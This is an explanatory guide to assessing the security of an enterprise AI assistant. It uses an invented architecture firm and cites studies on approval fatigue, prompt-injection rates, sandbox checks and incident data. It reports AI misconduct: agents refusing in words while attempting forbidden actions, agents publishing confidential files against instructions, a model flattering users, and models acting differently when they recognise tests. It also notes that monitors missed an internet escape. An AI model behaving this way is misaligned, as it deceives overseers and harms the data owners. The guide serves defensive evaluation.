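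An assessor can test the label "internal-only" by listing every outside system the internal system can contact and every safeguard that the public version has and the internal one lacks. The models in Anthropic's tests could reach the whole internet, so an accurate list of outside systems would have included it.

### Human approval

The third assurance is that a person approves each action before it happens. If the person reads and understands the request, this is a strong protection against both planted instructions and honest mistakes. It also fits Meta's Rule of Two, which calls for supervision when an agent has all three risky properties.

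Human approval becomes less reliable when people get tired of being asked. By default, Claude Code used to request permission before it ran a command or changed a file, which could mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Most such requests are routine, and a programmer in the middle of a task who has approved forty harmless ones may approve the next without reading it. Security specialists call this approval fatigue.

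Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated alternative launched in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate, but on average approves about 29 of the 30 bad ones. An assessor therefore also needs to know whether reviewers rejected the bad requests.

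When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that people do read requests that are larger and less frequent, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A company whose policy says that a person approves every command should first check whether its staff have turned off the prompts.

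#### What happened when testers saw a dangerous request

Anthropic measured attention directly in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic had changed only the prompt's text, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.

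The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain only part of the drop, because people who click quickly may also get through more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so programmers protecting a real database might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check when it published these results. Even so, a real approver would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to provide the protection that "human-approved" implies.

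The automated check, a model that evaluates each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having a tired human review every command as well would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

People are still useful as reviewers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions, the automated check missed 17%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined involved judging whether the user had consented to something, which the user is well placed to know. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Approvers are more likely to read requests when they get a few important ones a day instead of hundreds of trivial ones.

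### Checking the network, the logs and the approvers

All three assurances can be replaced by measurements that take an afternoon or so to set up.

An administrator can check isolation by using the agent's own machine and account to try to contact a harmless server that the company controls. If the server records a visit, the environment isn't sealed. A failed attempt shows only that one route is closed, so the administrator also has to list the other systems that the environment can contact and find out whether those have connections of their own. Asking the model whether it has internet access isn't enough, since it may only repeat its prompt. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, because a configuration that was once correct may no longer be.

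The architecture firm could run this test on the in-house server described earlier. The firm was relying on a block on outside websites to close 18 of the 30 routes. If the test request gets through, all 18 are still open.

Logs record what a system did when nobody was testing it. AISI discovered its incident after noticing unusual data transfers out of its systems. Reading a random sample of logs is a poor way to find something rare. If a reviewer had picked 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six bad runs would have been 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. Anthropic later searched all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then examined the 9.2 million that this search flagged, about 2% of the total. A company can do the same on a small scale by filtering its network log for addresses that aren't on an approved list and having someone read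 the matching entries.

Network logs are also harder to dispute than a model's account of its actions. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, said in August that, based on an initial scan, it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own tests. Anthropic's first review missed a case, so METR's scan may have too.

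A monitor needs testing as well. The administrator's request to the harmless server should trigger an alert. If nobody gets in touch by the next morning, either the alert didn't fire or nobody acted on it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten practices, including validating monitors and verifying containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

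To test its approvers, the company can copy the design of Anthropic's study and plant a few bad requests, which do no damage if approved, among the real ones. It should tell staff in advance to expect occasional tests, but not when. Some of the planted requests should come late in a long session, when attention is lowest. A handful of successes doesn't prove much, because an approver who catches only 74% of bad requests still has about a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten.

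An earlier suggestion for the firm's assistant was to have employees approve each outgoing message and its recipient. The firm could test this by planting drafts addressed to a stranger, with a dummy contract attached. If employees approve several of them, the firm should stop relying on approval to limit replies and have the mail server reject any recipient outside the company, no matter how many messages have already gone out that day.

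## Testing the system that will be deployed

A few trial messages are enough to check that a mail server rejects outside recipients, because it applies the same rule to every message. But a language model may ignore a planted instruction 99 times and follow it the next time, so the architecture firm has to run the whole assistant many times to find out how often that happens. Those runs have to use the same permissions, kinds of document and display that its staff will use.

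### Setting up the test

The firm can create a test account with an ordinary employee's permissions and fill its mailbox and folders with invented contracts, each naming a client who exists nowhere else. The tester uses the same browser as the staff, because in several of the Copilot attacks the browser sent the data out. Any outside address in the planted instructions belongs to a server that the firm controls, so an invented client's name in that server's log shows that data leaked. Before testing, the firm should confirm that the test system can't reach anyone else's computers, given the evaluation incidents of 2026.

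Testers should send hostile content through each of the five channels: email, invitations, shared folders, web pages and links that pre-fill a prompt. Other tests involve no attacker. For example, a tester might ask for a client's fee when the folder holds both a draft and a signed contract, or ask the assistant to "tidy up" a folder and then count the files to see whether any are missing.

The tester should judge the results from logs and files, not from the assistant's own description of what it did. VERA, the testing system in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), does this by checking the agent's tool calls and the final state of the accounts. Average attack success rates reached 93.9% across four agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. But in the tests that produced that rate, the attacker also wrote the user's messages, which gave it far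 more control than a stranger who emails an architect would have. The firm can use the method without expecting the same rate.

Runs that fail before the agent reaches the risky step should be counted separately, because an agent that never opens a file has no chance to leak it. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with real tools in a sealed environment. Between 35% and 49% of the tasks failed before the risky step, often because the agent couldn't log in or navigate a website. If 120 of the firm's 300 runs end this way, only the other 180 provide evidence about safety, and a better model that gets past the login page could start leaking files.

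### From one attempt to many

Suppose one planted email has a probability p of making the assistant leak something. It fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
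| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A 1% attack success rate sounds much safer than it is, because a thief who wants one contract needs to succeed only once, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

For ordinary mistakes, the average number, k × p, is usually more useful. If 200 employees each ask ten questions a day and 0.1% of the answers contain a serious error, the firm should expect about two serious errors a day. The firm can tolerate this if someone checks the important answers, but not if the assistant sends its answers straight to clients.

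### The rule of three

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

p = 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 trials without a success, the true rate could still be about 1%.

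At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A clean test is therefore weak evidence of safety against someone who can make as many attempts as the testers did. If the firm wants 95% confidence that 1,000 attempts would have no more than a 5% chance of producing even one theft, it would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.005%, which would take roughly 58,000 clean trials. Blocking the outbound channel would be much cheaper.

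How the firm spreads its trials also matters. A theft could take any of 30 routes, so 300 trials could mean ten on each. If none succeeds, the average success rate across the routes is probably below 1%. But ten trials without a theft on a single route are still consistent with a rate of about 26% there. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers of trials.) An attacker who finds the weak route will keep using it, so the firm should use most of its trials on the routes it cannot block.

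### What independence assumes

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Real attempts break these assumptions in two ways, one of which makes the formula's answer too high and the other too low.

Attackers who adapt do better than the formula predicts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 43%, compared with 9.6% if the attacker learns nothing. Adaptation also weakens the rule of three, since 300 failures with known attacks provide very little evidence about an attack that someone invents next month. For example, GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 of CAISI's public attacks but not PromptArmor's FrontierBreach.

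Differences between tasks have the opposite effect, making repeated attacks less likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests. If half the tasks in a test are impossible to attack and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success, the average is 1%. If every task had that 1% chance, 100 attempts on one task would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Here the chance for a randomly chosen task is only 43%, because repeated attempts always fail on the impossible half.

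Testers can measure repeated attempts directly instead of relying on the formula. They let an attacker, or a program simulating one, keep trying and adjusting, then record how often the attacker has succeeded within one attempt, ten attempts and so on.

### Reading a system card

Some developers publish such results in a system card, the report on a model's abilities and safety tests that accompanies its release. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results separately by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.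 With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%.

Which of these figures matters to a buyer depends on the planned use and on how many tries an attacker will get. If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% chance would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. It took 200, probably because some of the attacks were much harder than others, as in the example of the impossible tasks.

Opus 4.6 is now several generations old, and its figures shouldn't be used to judge a newer model. In a June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agents, listed in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Buyers also have to check which version a result describes. For example, Anthropic's *System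 Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation covers a single underlying model released as both Fable and Mythos, which have different levels of safeguards.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. The November card reports that in 43% of automated behavioural audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction. These were general audits of behaviour, so the 43% can't be used to correct a prompt-injection score, but it is still a reason for the firm to make its tests look like a normal working day, with the planted email placed among ordinary ones such as invoices and lunch invitations.

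Even a perfect card would not describe the firm's assistant, which has its own connections and instructions. The card can still help the firm decide which models to test.

### When a model refuses in words and acts anyway

Many safety tests check whether a model's written reply refuses a harmful request. That is a reasonable test for a chatbot with no tools. For an agent, the written refusal is a proxy for what matters, which is whether the agent carries out the request.

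In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira measured both in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. In each field, seven scenarios asked for something forbidden, such as exporting patients' records. Five of the seven used a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, and two asked directly. Two more scenarios made legitimate requests, to check that the scoring didn't flag normal work.

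Every scenario ran with three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives its model. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use its tools freely. With repetitions, this produced 17,420 usable results. The tests used a fixed set of rules, rather than another AI model, to identify forbidden tool calls.

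With the prompt that encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in words, without revealing personal data, in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79.3%) it also attempted the forbidden action. The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. Telling the models to check authorisation lowered the rates to between 1.0% and 31.3%.

The 79.3% is a share of the refusals, not of all requests. GPT-5.2 attempted something forbidden in about 84% of all its runs with that prompt, and in roughly 86% of the runs without a clean refusal. Someone who read only the model's words would therefore have learned almost nothing about what it had done.

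The study has limits that matter to a buyer. The simulated tools returned data to anyone, and Cartagena and Teixeira counted attempts, which a real system's permissions might have blocked. In some runs, the model may have looked up the data and then declined to pass it on. Looking it up is still a breach if the model should never have opened the records, but a smaller one than publishing them. All six models now have successors, so the rates are out of date.

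The study's main safety score could mislead too. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden actions in 80% of runs, while no other model exceeded 33%. But Claude used no tools at all in 74% of its runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira looked only at runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden actions in just 11% to 24% of them. A company that needs an agent to use tools regularly can't expect it to avoid forbidden actions 80% of the time.

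GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions in 16% of runs with the encouraging system prompt and 73% with the cautious one. A company that edits its assistant's instructions after testing, perhaps to make it more helpful, may therefore be running a much less safe system than the one it tested.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried their own software, which anyone can inspect, to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from what the tools returned. It significantly reduced leaks for every model under the neutral prompt, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. A tester who counts only completed leaks would see the improvement and miss how heavily the system now depends on the software to block those calls.

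### Good ratings and the GPT-4o update

A test can also be accurate but leave out the behaviour that matters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and went along with impulsive plans.

OpenAI said in early May that the update had done well in offline evaluations, which test a model before the public uses it. In small trials, real users had also seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no specific test for flattery, so the company had to weigh this vague warning against good results. It relied on the results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

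The ratings probably reflected what people liked, but someone who plans to put their savings into a hopeless business may well prefer praise to a warning, at least on the day they ask. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which it believed had weakened the main signal limiting flattery. User approval had therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

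OpenAI said it would in future be willing to block a release over concerns about behaviour, even when user trials looked good. Not every tester's unease is justified, and a company that blocked a release each time would release very little. A sensible response to "something feels off" is to ask for examples and turn them into a test. The architecture firm could do this on a small scale by having a tester tell the assistant that a corridor is allowed to be 90 centimetres wide, when the document it has been given specifies 120, and check whether it agrees.

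### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

Companies without the time to run tests often turn to industry surveys. In June 2026, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ), by Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, scored 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage could follow, and how strong their defences were. It found that only 11% were both capable and well defended.

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) turned this into a headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". But the reviewers scored each agent's default settings from public evidence, such as vendors' documentation, published flaws and outside research, rather than by giving the agents a document. The 11% also leaves out another 33% of agents that met the same standard of defence but offered attackers less to target. In total, 44% of the agents had defences the reviewers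 considered adequate.

The overall score needs careful reading. Adversa AI, the company that leads the project, publishes the formula:

Score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A is the attack surface and B the possible damage, each from 1 to 10, and D is the strength of the defences, from 0 to 15. When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is B. Two agents with that level of defence, one that could do little damage (B = 2) and one that could do a great deal (B = 8), therefore score 2 and 8. On the suggested scale, the first is a "critical risk" and the second a "minimal risk". This is meant to reward capability that comes with matching defences. But a firm that wants a narrow email sorter should ignore the overall score and look at the separate figures for damage and defence.

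Neelou and colleagues also report that 83% of the defences they credited had no publicly verifiable evidence to support them. These defences may still work well, but the figure is consistent with the shortage of published safety tests reported in the AI Agent Index.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) called the assessment independent, but Adversa AI sells AI security and benefits when buyers worry about agents. Readers can check the published scoring rules, which partly makes up for this. The review also advises buyers to score each agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has set it up, which counts against relying on the review's own rankings. The architecture firm plans to restrict links, images and replies, so a score for the default settings would describe a different system from the one it will deploy.

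### Cyberhaven's 87 leaks in 100 runs

Cyberhaven, a data-security company, asked agents running on five models to write and publish a report on six months of product performance, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). The agents could read internal documents, including confidential board papers and customer data. Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs, although nobody attacked the agents. The models came from DeepSeek, Anthropic, Moonshot, Alibaba and OpenAI, and the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026).

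The three open-weight models leaked in 57 of their 60 runs, and the other two models leaked in 30 of their 40. Business Quarter reports that the agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway.

Asking the user for permission did little to help. When an agent asked, the researchers' simulated user told it to use its own judgement. That is a realistic answer from a busy manager, but it makes a leak more likely. But in 69 of the 87 cases, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. An approval step gives little protection if the agent decides when to ask and what to mention, so the publishing system itself has to hold the report until a person releases it.

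An automated system classified the results, and people reviewed 29 of the runs. They confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the system's exact classification in 26. The count of leaks is therefore probably about right for this test. But all 100 runs used one task in one invented company, so we can't infer from them how often agents leak in general.

LeadDev describes a broader benchmark, CI-Work, with 125 simulated office tasks that include reports to managers and messages to staff. Leak rates ranged from 16% to 51%, according to daily.dev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data*. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but CI-Work's lower rates are a reason not to treat 87% as typical.

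Cyberhaven was also selling a security product for AI agents, which it had launched on 5 November 2026 (Cyberhaven, 2026), less than three weeks before 商傳媒 covered the results. The researchers didn't include that product in the experiment, so the experiment provides no evidence that it would have prevented any of the 87 leaks.

The architecture firm can run its own version in an afternoon. It puts a confidential fee sheet for an invented client in a project folder, asks the assistant 20 times for a public summary of the project, and searches each draft for the client's name and the fees. One leak is enough reason to deny the assistant access to fee sheets when it writes for the public. If all 20 drafts are clean, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 15% by the rule of three, so someone should read each summary before it goes on the website.

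## Weighing the evidence and recording the decision

The architecture firm now has several kinds of evidence about its assistant, including the plan it bought and the results of its tests, and must decide how much each should count. Doctors have the same problem with medical tests. A good result lowers the chance of disease, but the size of the drop depends on the test and on how likely the disease was beforehand.

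### How far a feature should move an estimate

The usual method works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After new evidence,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A reassuring feature's likelihood ratio is the share of unsafe systems that have the feature divided by the share of safe systems that have it. If the ratio is 1, the feature is equally common in both groups and the assessor learns nothing from it. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more the feature should reassure the assessor.

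*Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) uses the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as an example. A negative result multiplies the odds of cancer by about 0.3. If an 80-year-old man had an 80% chance of cancer before the test, a negative result lowers the odds from 4:1 to 1.2:1, which is still a 55% chance. Treating that result as an all-clear would be wrong for more than half of such men.

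The figures in the next example are invented. Suppose 20% of assistants like the firm's have an open theft path, meaning that an outsider could get private data out. The label "enterprise tier" is true of 70% of the assistants with such a path and 80% of those without. A security test finds nothing in 20% of the assistants with a path, because it misses the weakness, and in 95% of those without. Out of 1,000 assistants, the numbers are:

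| Group | With an open path | Without one | Chance of an open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assistants | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Enterprise tier | 140 | 640 | 18% |
| Clean test | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Enterprise tier and clean test | 28 | 608 | 4.4% |

The ratio is 0.875 for the enterprise tier and 0.21 for the clean test. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a plant disease, gives a common scale for reading such ratios. A ratio below 0.1 means a large shift, and one from 0.2 to 0.5 means a small shift that sometimes matters. The clean test therefore produces only a small shift, and the enterprise tier, with a ratio much closer to 1, produces an even smaller one. The enterprise tier is also the weaker evidence when the finding is unfavorable. Lacking it would raise the chance of an open path only to 27%, while a test that found a leak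 would raise it to 80%.

The 20% miss rate depends on the number of trials. If an open path leaks in 1% of attempts, a test of about 160 trials will miss it 20% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The last row of the table also assumes that the test works equally well on enterprise products. If leaks from those products are harder to spot, as when Microsoft's own servers sent the data out minutes after the conversation, a test that finds no leak should count for less.

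The earlier rule for skipping a review compared its cost with the expected loss from an uncaught flaw. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) turns a similar comparison into a limit on the likelihood ratio. The evidence is strong enough to deploy when its combined ratio is no higher than

1 / (L × old odds)

where L is the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. With the earlier figures, a $500,000 loss and a $5,000 review, L is 100 and the ratio has to be 0.04 or lower. The enterprise tier and the clean test together reach only 0.18. A second clean test would bring the figure to 0.039, but only if it were independent of the first. Running the same test again would probably miss the same weakness.

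### Why incident lists can't supply the figures

To calculate a real likelihood ratio for the enterprise tier, an assessor would have to know how common that tier is among assistants with an open path and among those without one. An incident list isn't enough, because it covers only some of the failures and none of the safe systems.

The failures on it are also a poor sample, because popular products attract more researchers and reporters. The AI Incident Database is a public collection that relies mainly on news stories. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted its entries and found the most for Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and miss incidents that nobody reports.

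Counts of software flaws have the same weakness. Christey and Martin (2013), who each maintained a database of such flaws, complained about it in *Buying Into the Bias*. Two researchers had caused a huge jump in one product's count by concentrating on it. Another prominent researcher had stopped publishing details of new flaws and kept them as a commercial advantage, which lowers a count without making any product safer.

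Researchers also publish their successes more readily than their failures. A team that spends a month trying and failing to extract data from an assistant has little to report. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. The two groups may have studied different kinds of question, so publication habits may not explain the whole gap, and the figures can't be assumed to hold for security research.

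Some published flaws are doubtful too. In *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025) traced 1,803 flaws that security researchers had claimed in papers, each with an official CVE number like the one for EchoLeak. For 34% of them, they found either no public confirmation or a dispute from the software's maintainers. An unconfirmed flaw may still be real. CVE counts can also be too low, because a company that assigns the numbers for its own products can look safer by assigning few.

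The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on uses in which nothing went wrong. For example, in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million American conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which people sought help with such thoughts rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and the researchers give only a 59% probability to their reading that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

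The incident lists were a much weaker guide. In the OECD's monitor, 77 entries for 2025 matched the question, but three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general news stories.

Before an incident appears on a list, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database's maintainers then have to pick up the report and judge that it fits their definition. If half of all incidents passed each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the list. A theft through an image request would often go undetected. An assessor also cannot apply a standard correction, because over time some errors raise the count and others lower it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention inflates the number of reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy.

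A company's own records are a better source. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends audit data from the organisations that run the systems, along with logs of near misses. The company with 40 assistants in the first section could calculate a ratio this way. Its reassuring feature was present in four of the eight flawed assistants and 26 of the 32 sound ones, which gives a ratio of 0.62. With so few systems, a single assistant can change the result considerably. If five of the flawed assistants had had the feature, the ratio would have been 0.77.

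The EchoLeak incident proved that an enterprise tier is not sufficient to prevent theft, but it did not prove that the tier is useless. In the invented example, the tier would still lower the chance of theft from 20% to 18% even if researchers published 140 accurate reports of theft paths in enterprise assistants. A feature that does little to prevent theft may also do far more to prevent another harm, as a read-only account does with deletion.

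### Ranking by feature or by consequence

An assessor with many systems has to decide which ones deserve this much work. Ranking them by visible features is quick, and assessors usually agree on the result. Ranking them by consequence means asking what the worst plausible failure would do and whether anyone could undo it. The two methods can produce opposite rankings, as these invented systems show.

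| System | Ranked by feature | Ranked by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that searches clients' contracts | Low: read-only and internal | High: nobody can recall a stolen contract |
| Agent that renames pictures in a photo library | High: it can write | Low: staff can restore the old names |
| Website chatbot that gives opening hours | High: open to the public | Low: a visitor finds the door locked |
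| Assistant that answers questions about fire regulations | Low: read-only and internal | Critical if nobody checks: a building could get an unsafe exit |

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes four tiers based on consequence. The critical tier covers irreversible harm, for example in healthcare or infrastructure. The high tier covers significant but recoverable harm, such as a mistake in deploying code, and the moderate tier covers limited harm, such as a scheduling error. The low tier is for results that are easy to verify. The evidence required rises with the tier, from a brief self-assessment for the low tier to formal safety analysis and independent attack testing for the critical tier.

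Information retrieval is a questionable choice among the low tier's examples. A user can easily check a retrieved answer against the original document, but a correct answer doesn't show whether a contract left the company at the same time. The firm's assistant retrieves information, but the theft of a competition bid is irreversible. An assessor who followed the example instead of the definition would again be ranking by feature. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested its framework in practice.

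Singapore's official guidance relies less on any single feature. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists five factors that affect the severity of a failure and five that affect its likelihood. One factor includes whether an agent can write as well as read. Others include the sensitivity of the data, the reversibility of the agent's actions and the complexity of its task. Access to external systems is on both lists, because data can leak to those systems and hostile text can arrive from them. The framework doesn't weight the factors, so two assessors could still reach different conclusions about the same agent.

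IMDA includes an example from Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

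This is a sensible way to divide the work, but reversibility is easy to overestimate. Dayos classifies password resets as fully reversible. If the agent reset a password for an impostor, the company could change it again within minutes, but it couldn't undo whatever the impostor had read in the meantime.

The assessor should use consequence mainly to decide how much evidence to demand from the path analysis and the tests, not as a substitute for likelihood.

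### When a quick rule is enough

Most of the 200-person firm's requests will be for minor tools, and it may have one person to assess them. A $5,000 review isn't worth doing for a tool whose worst realistic loss is $2,000, even if the tool is certain to fail. Reviewing the photo renamer also leaves less time to review the assistant that reads contracts. And if approval takes two months, some employees will use their personal AI accounts in the meantime, which the company's contract terms and logs don't cover.

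A detailed estimate may also be less accurate than it looks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes direct estimates of risk as the best basis for decisions in theory, but too unreliable to depend on yet. The firm's calculation has this weakness because it starts from a guess of 20%. The enterprise tier and the clean test would lower the chance of an open path to 1% if the true starting figure were 5%, but only to 11% if it were 40%.

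Large companies also use quick rules. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, according to IMDA. Agents at the lower levels go through a lightweight process, while those at the higher levels can require an architecture review and testing.

The firm could approve a tool without review if it handles nothing confidential, changes only things that staff can restore, and produces work that a person reads before anyone relies on it. These conditions are quick to check, but they concern consequences, so a read-only contract search would still need review. The main danger is that staff may start using a tool for something the firm didn't approve, such as pasting a client's contract into a translation tool meant for public brochures. The firm can limit this by stating the permitted use in the approval and checking a few of the tools at random each year.

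### The firm's decision

The firm's main assistant handles contracts, so it doesn't qualify for the quick rule. The table shows what happened to each feature that someone had offered as reassurance. Both the firm and the results are invented.

| Feature | Claim it was meant to support | What the firm found | Path that remained | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | It can't harm our files | The account couldn't edit a dummy drawing but could delete a dummy meeting | Deleting meetings; sending out what it reads | Removed the permission to delete meetings | Credit against lost files, not theft |
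| No plugins | It has nothing to leak through | Web search, document saving and code execution were built in | Search queries, saved documents, running code | Turned off saving and code; moved web search to a session without the firm's data | Keep plugins out |
| Enterprise plan | Client data is safe | The contract rules out training on it; the only defence against planted emails is a filter | An email that gets past the filter | Put bids and payroll out of the assistant's reach | Buy it for the contract terms |
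| Internal use only | No stranger can steer it | Outsiders' text could arrive in five ways | All five | Blocked links and images from outside addresses | No credit against theft |
| Staff approve each reply | Nobody would send a contract to a stranger | Staff approved 6 of 20 planted drafts | An employee who approves without reading | The mail server rejects outside recipients; automatic forwarding is off | Keep approval to catch ordinary mistakes |
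| Smaller model | A weak model can do little harm | It obeyed planted instructions in 15 of 300 trials; the larger model did so in 2 | The same routes as with the larger model | Chose the larger model | No credit for size |
| Open weights on the firm's own server | Nothing leaves the building | Nobody had time to install security fixes | An outdated server, and the same planted emails | Stayed with the hosted version | Reject for now |

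The changes closed all 30 routes the firm had listed. The firm then repeated the 300 trials on the final configuration. The larger model again obeyed a planted instruction twice, but no invented client's name reached the test server. Those two failures are useful evidence because they show the blocks working even after the model had obeyed the instruction.

The firm could still have missed a way out, or an approved address could change hands as Salesforce's did. Suppose the firm puts the chance of an open path at 4.4%, as in the earlier example. With bids and payroll within reach, a theft might cost $500,000, so the expected loss is $22,000. That would justify another $5,000 review, if the review could find the path. Without those files, a theft might cost $50,000, and the expected loss of $2,200 is less than the price of the review. The firm has the same evidence in both cases, but removing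 the most valuable files reduced how much it needed.

None of these changes makes the assistant's answers more accurate. When the firm asked it 40 questions about fees, it took three answers from outdated drafts. Staff therefore have to check any fee or deadline against the signed contract before they use it, and they are not allowed to rely on the assistant for building regulations.

The firm approves the assistant for mail, calendars and ordinary project files for six months. It refuses access to payroll and competition bids.

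### A one-page record

The decision should fit on one page, so that the next assessor will read it. The firm's record could look like this:

| Item | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| System | Hosted assistant on the enterprise plan; exact model version; saved copy of all settings |
| Owner | The operations partner; the IT manager is the deputy |
| Job and users | Finding and summarising mail and project files; all 200 employees |
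| Harms considered | Theft of contracts; lost files; wrong fees, deadlines or building rules |
| Data out of reach | Payroll and competition bids |
| Features credited | Read-only account, against lost files; enterprise contract, against training on client data |
| Evidence | Permission check, 300 trials with planted instructions and 40 fee questions, with dates and the location of the logs |
| Remaining risk | An unknown way out, at roughly 4%; wrong answers that staff fail to check |
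| Who accepts that risk | The managing partner |
| Decision | Approved on 14 December 2026 with the settings above; staff check fees and deadlines |
| Expiry | 14 June 2027 |
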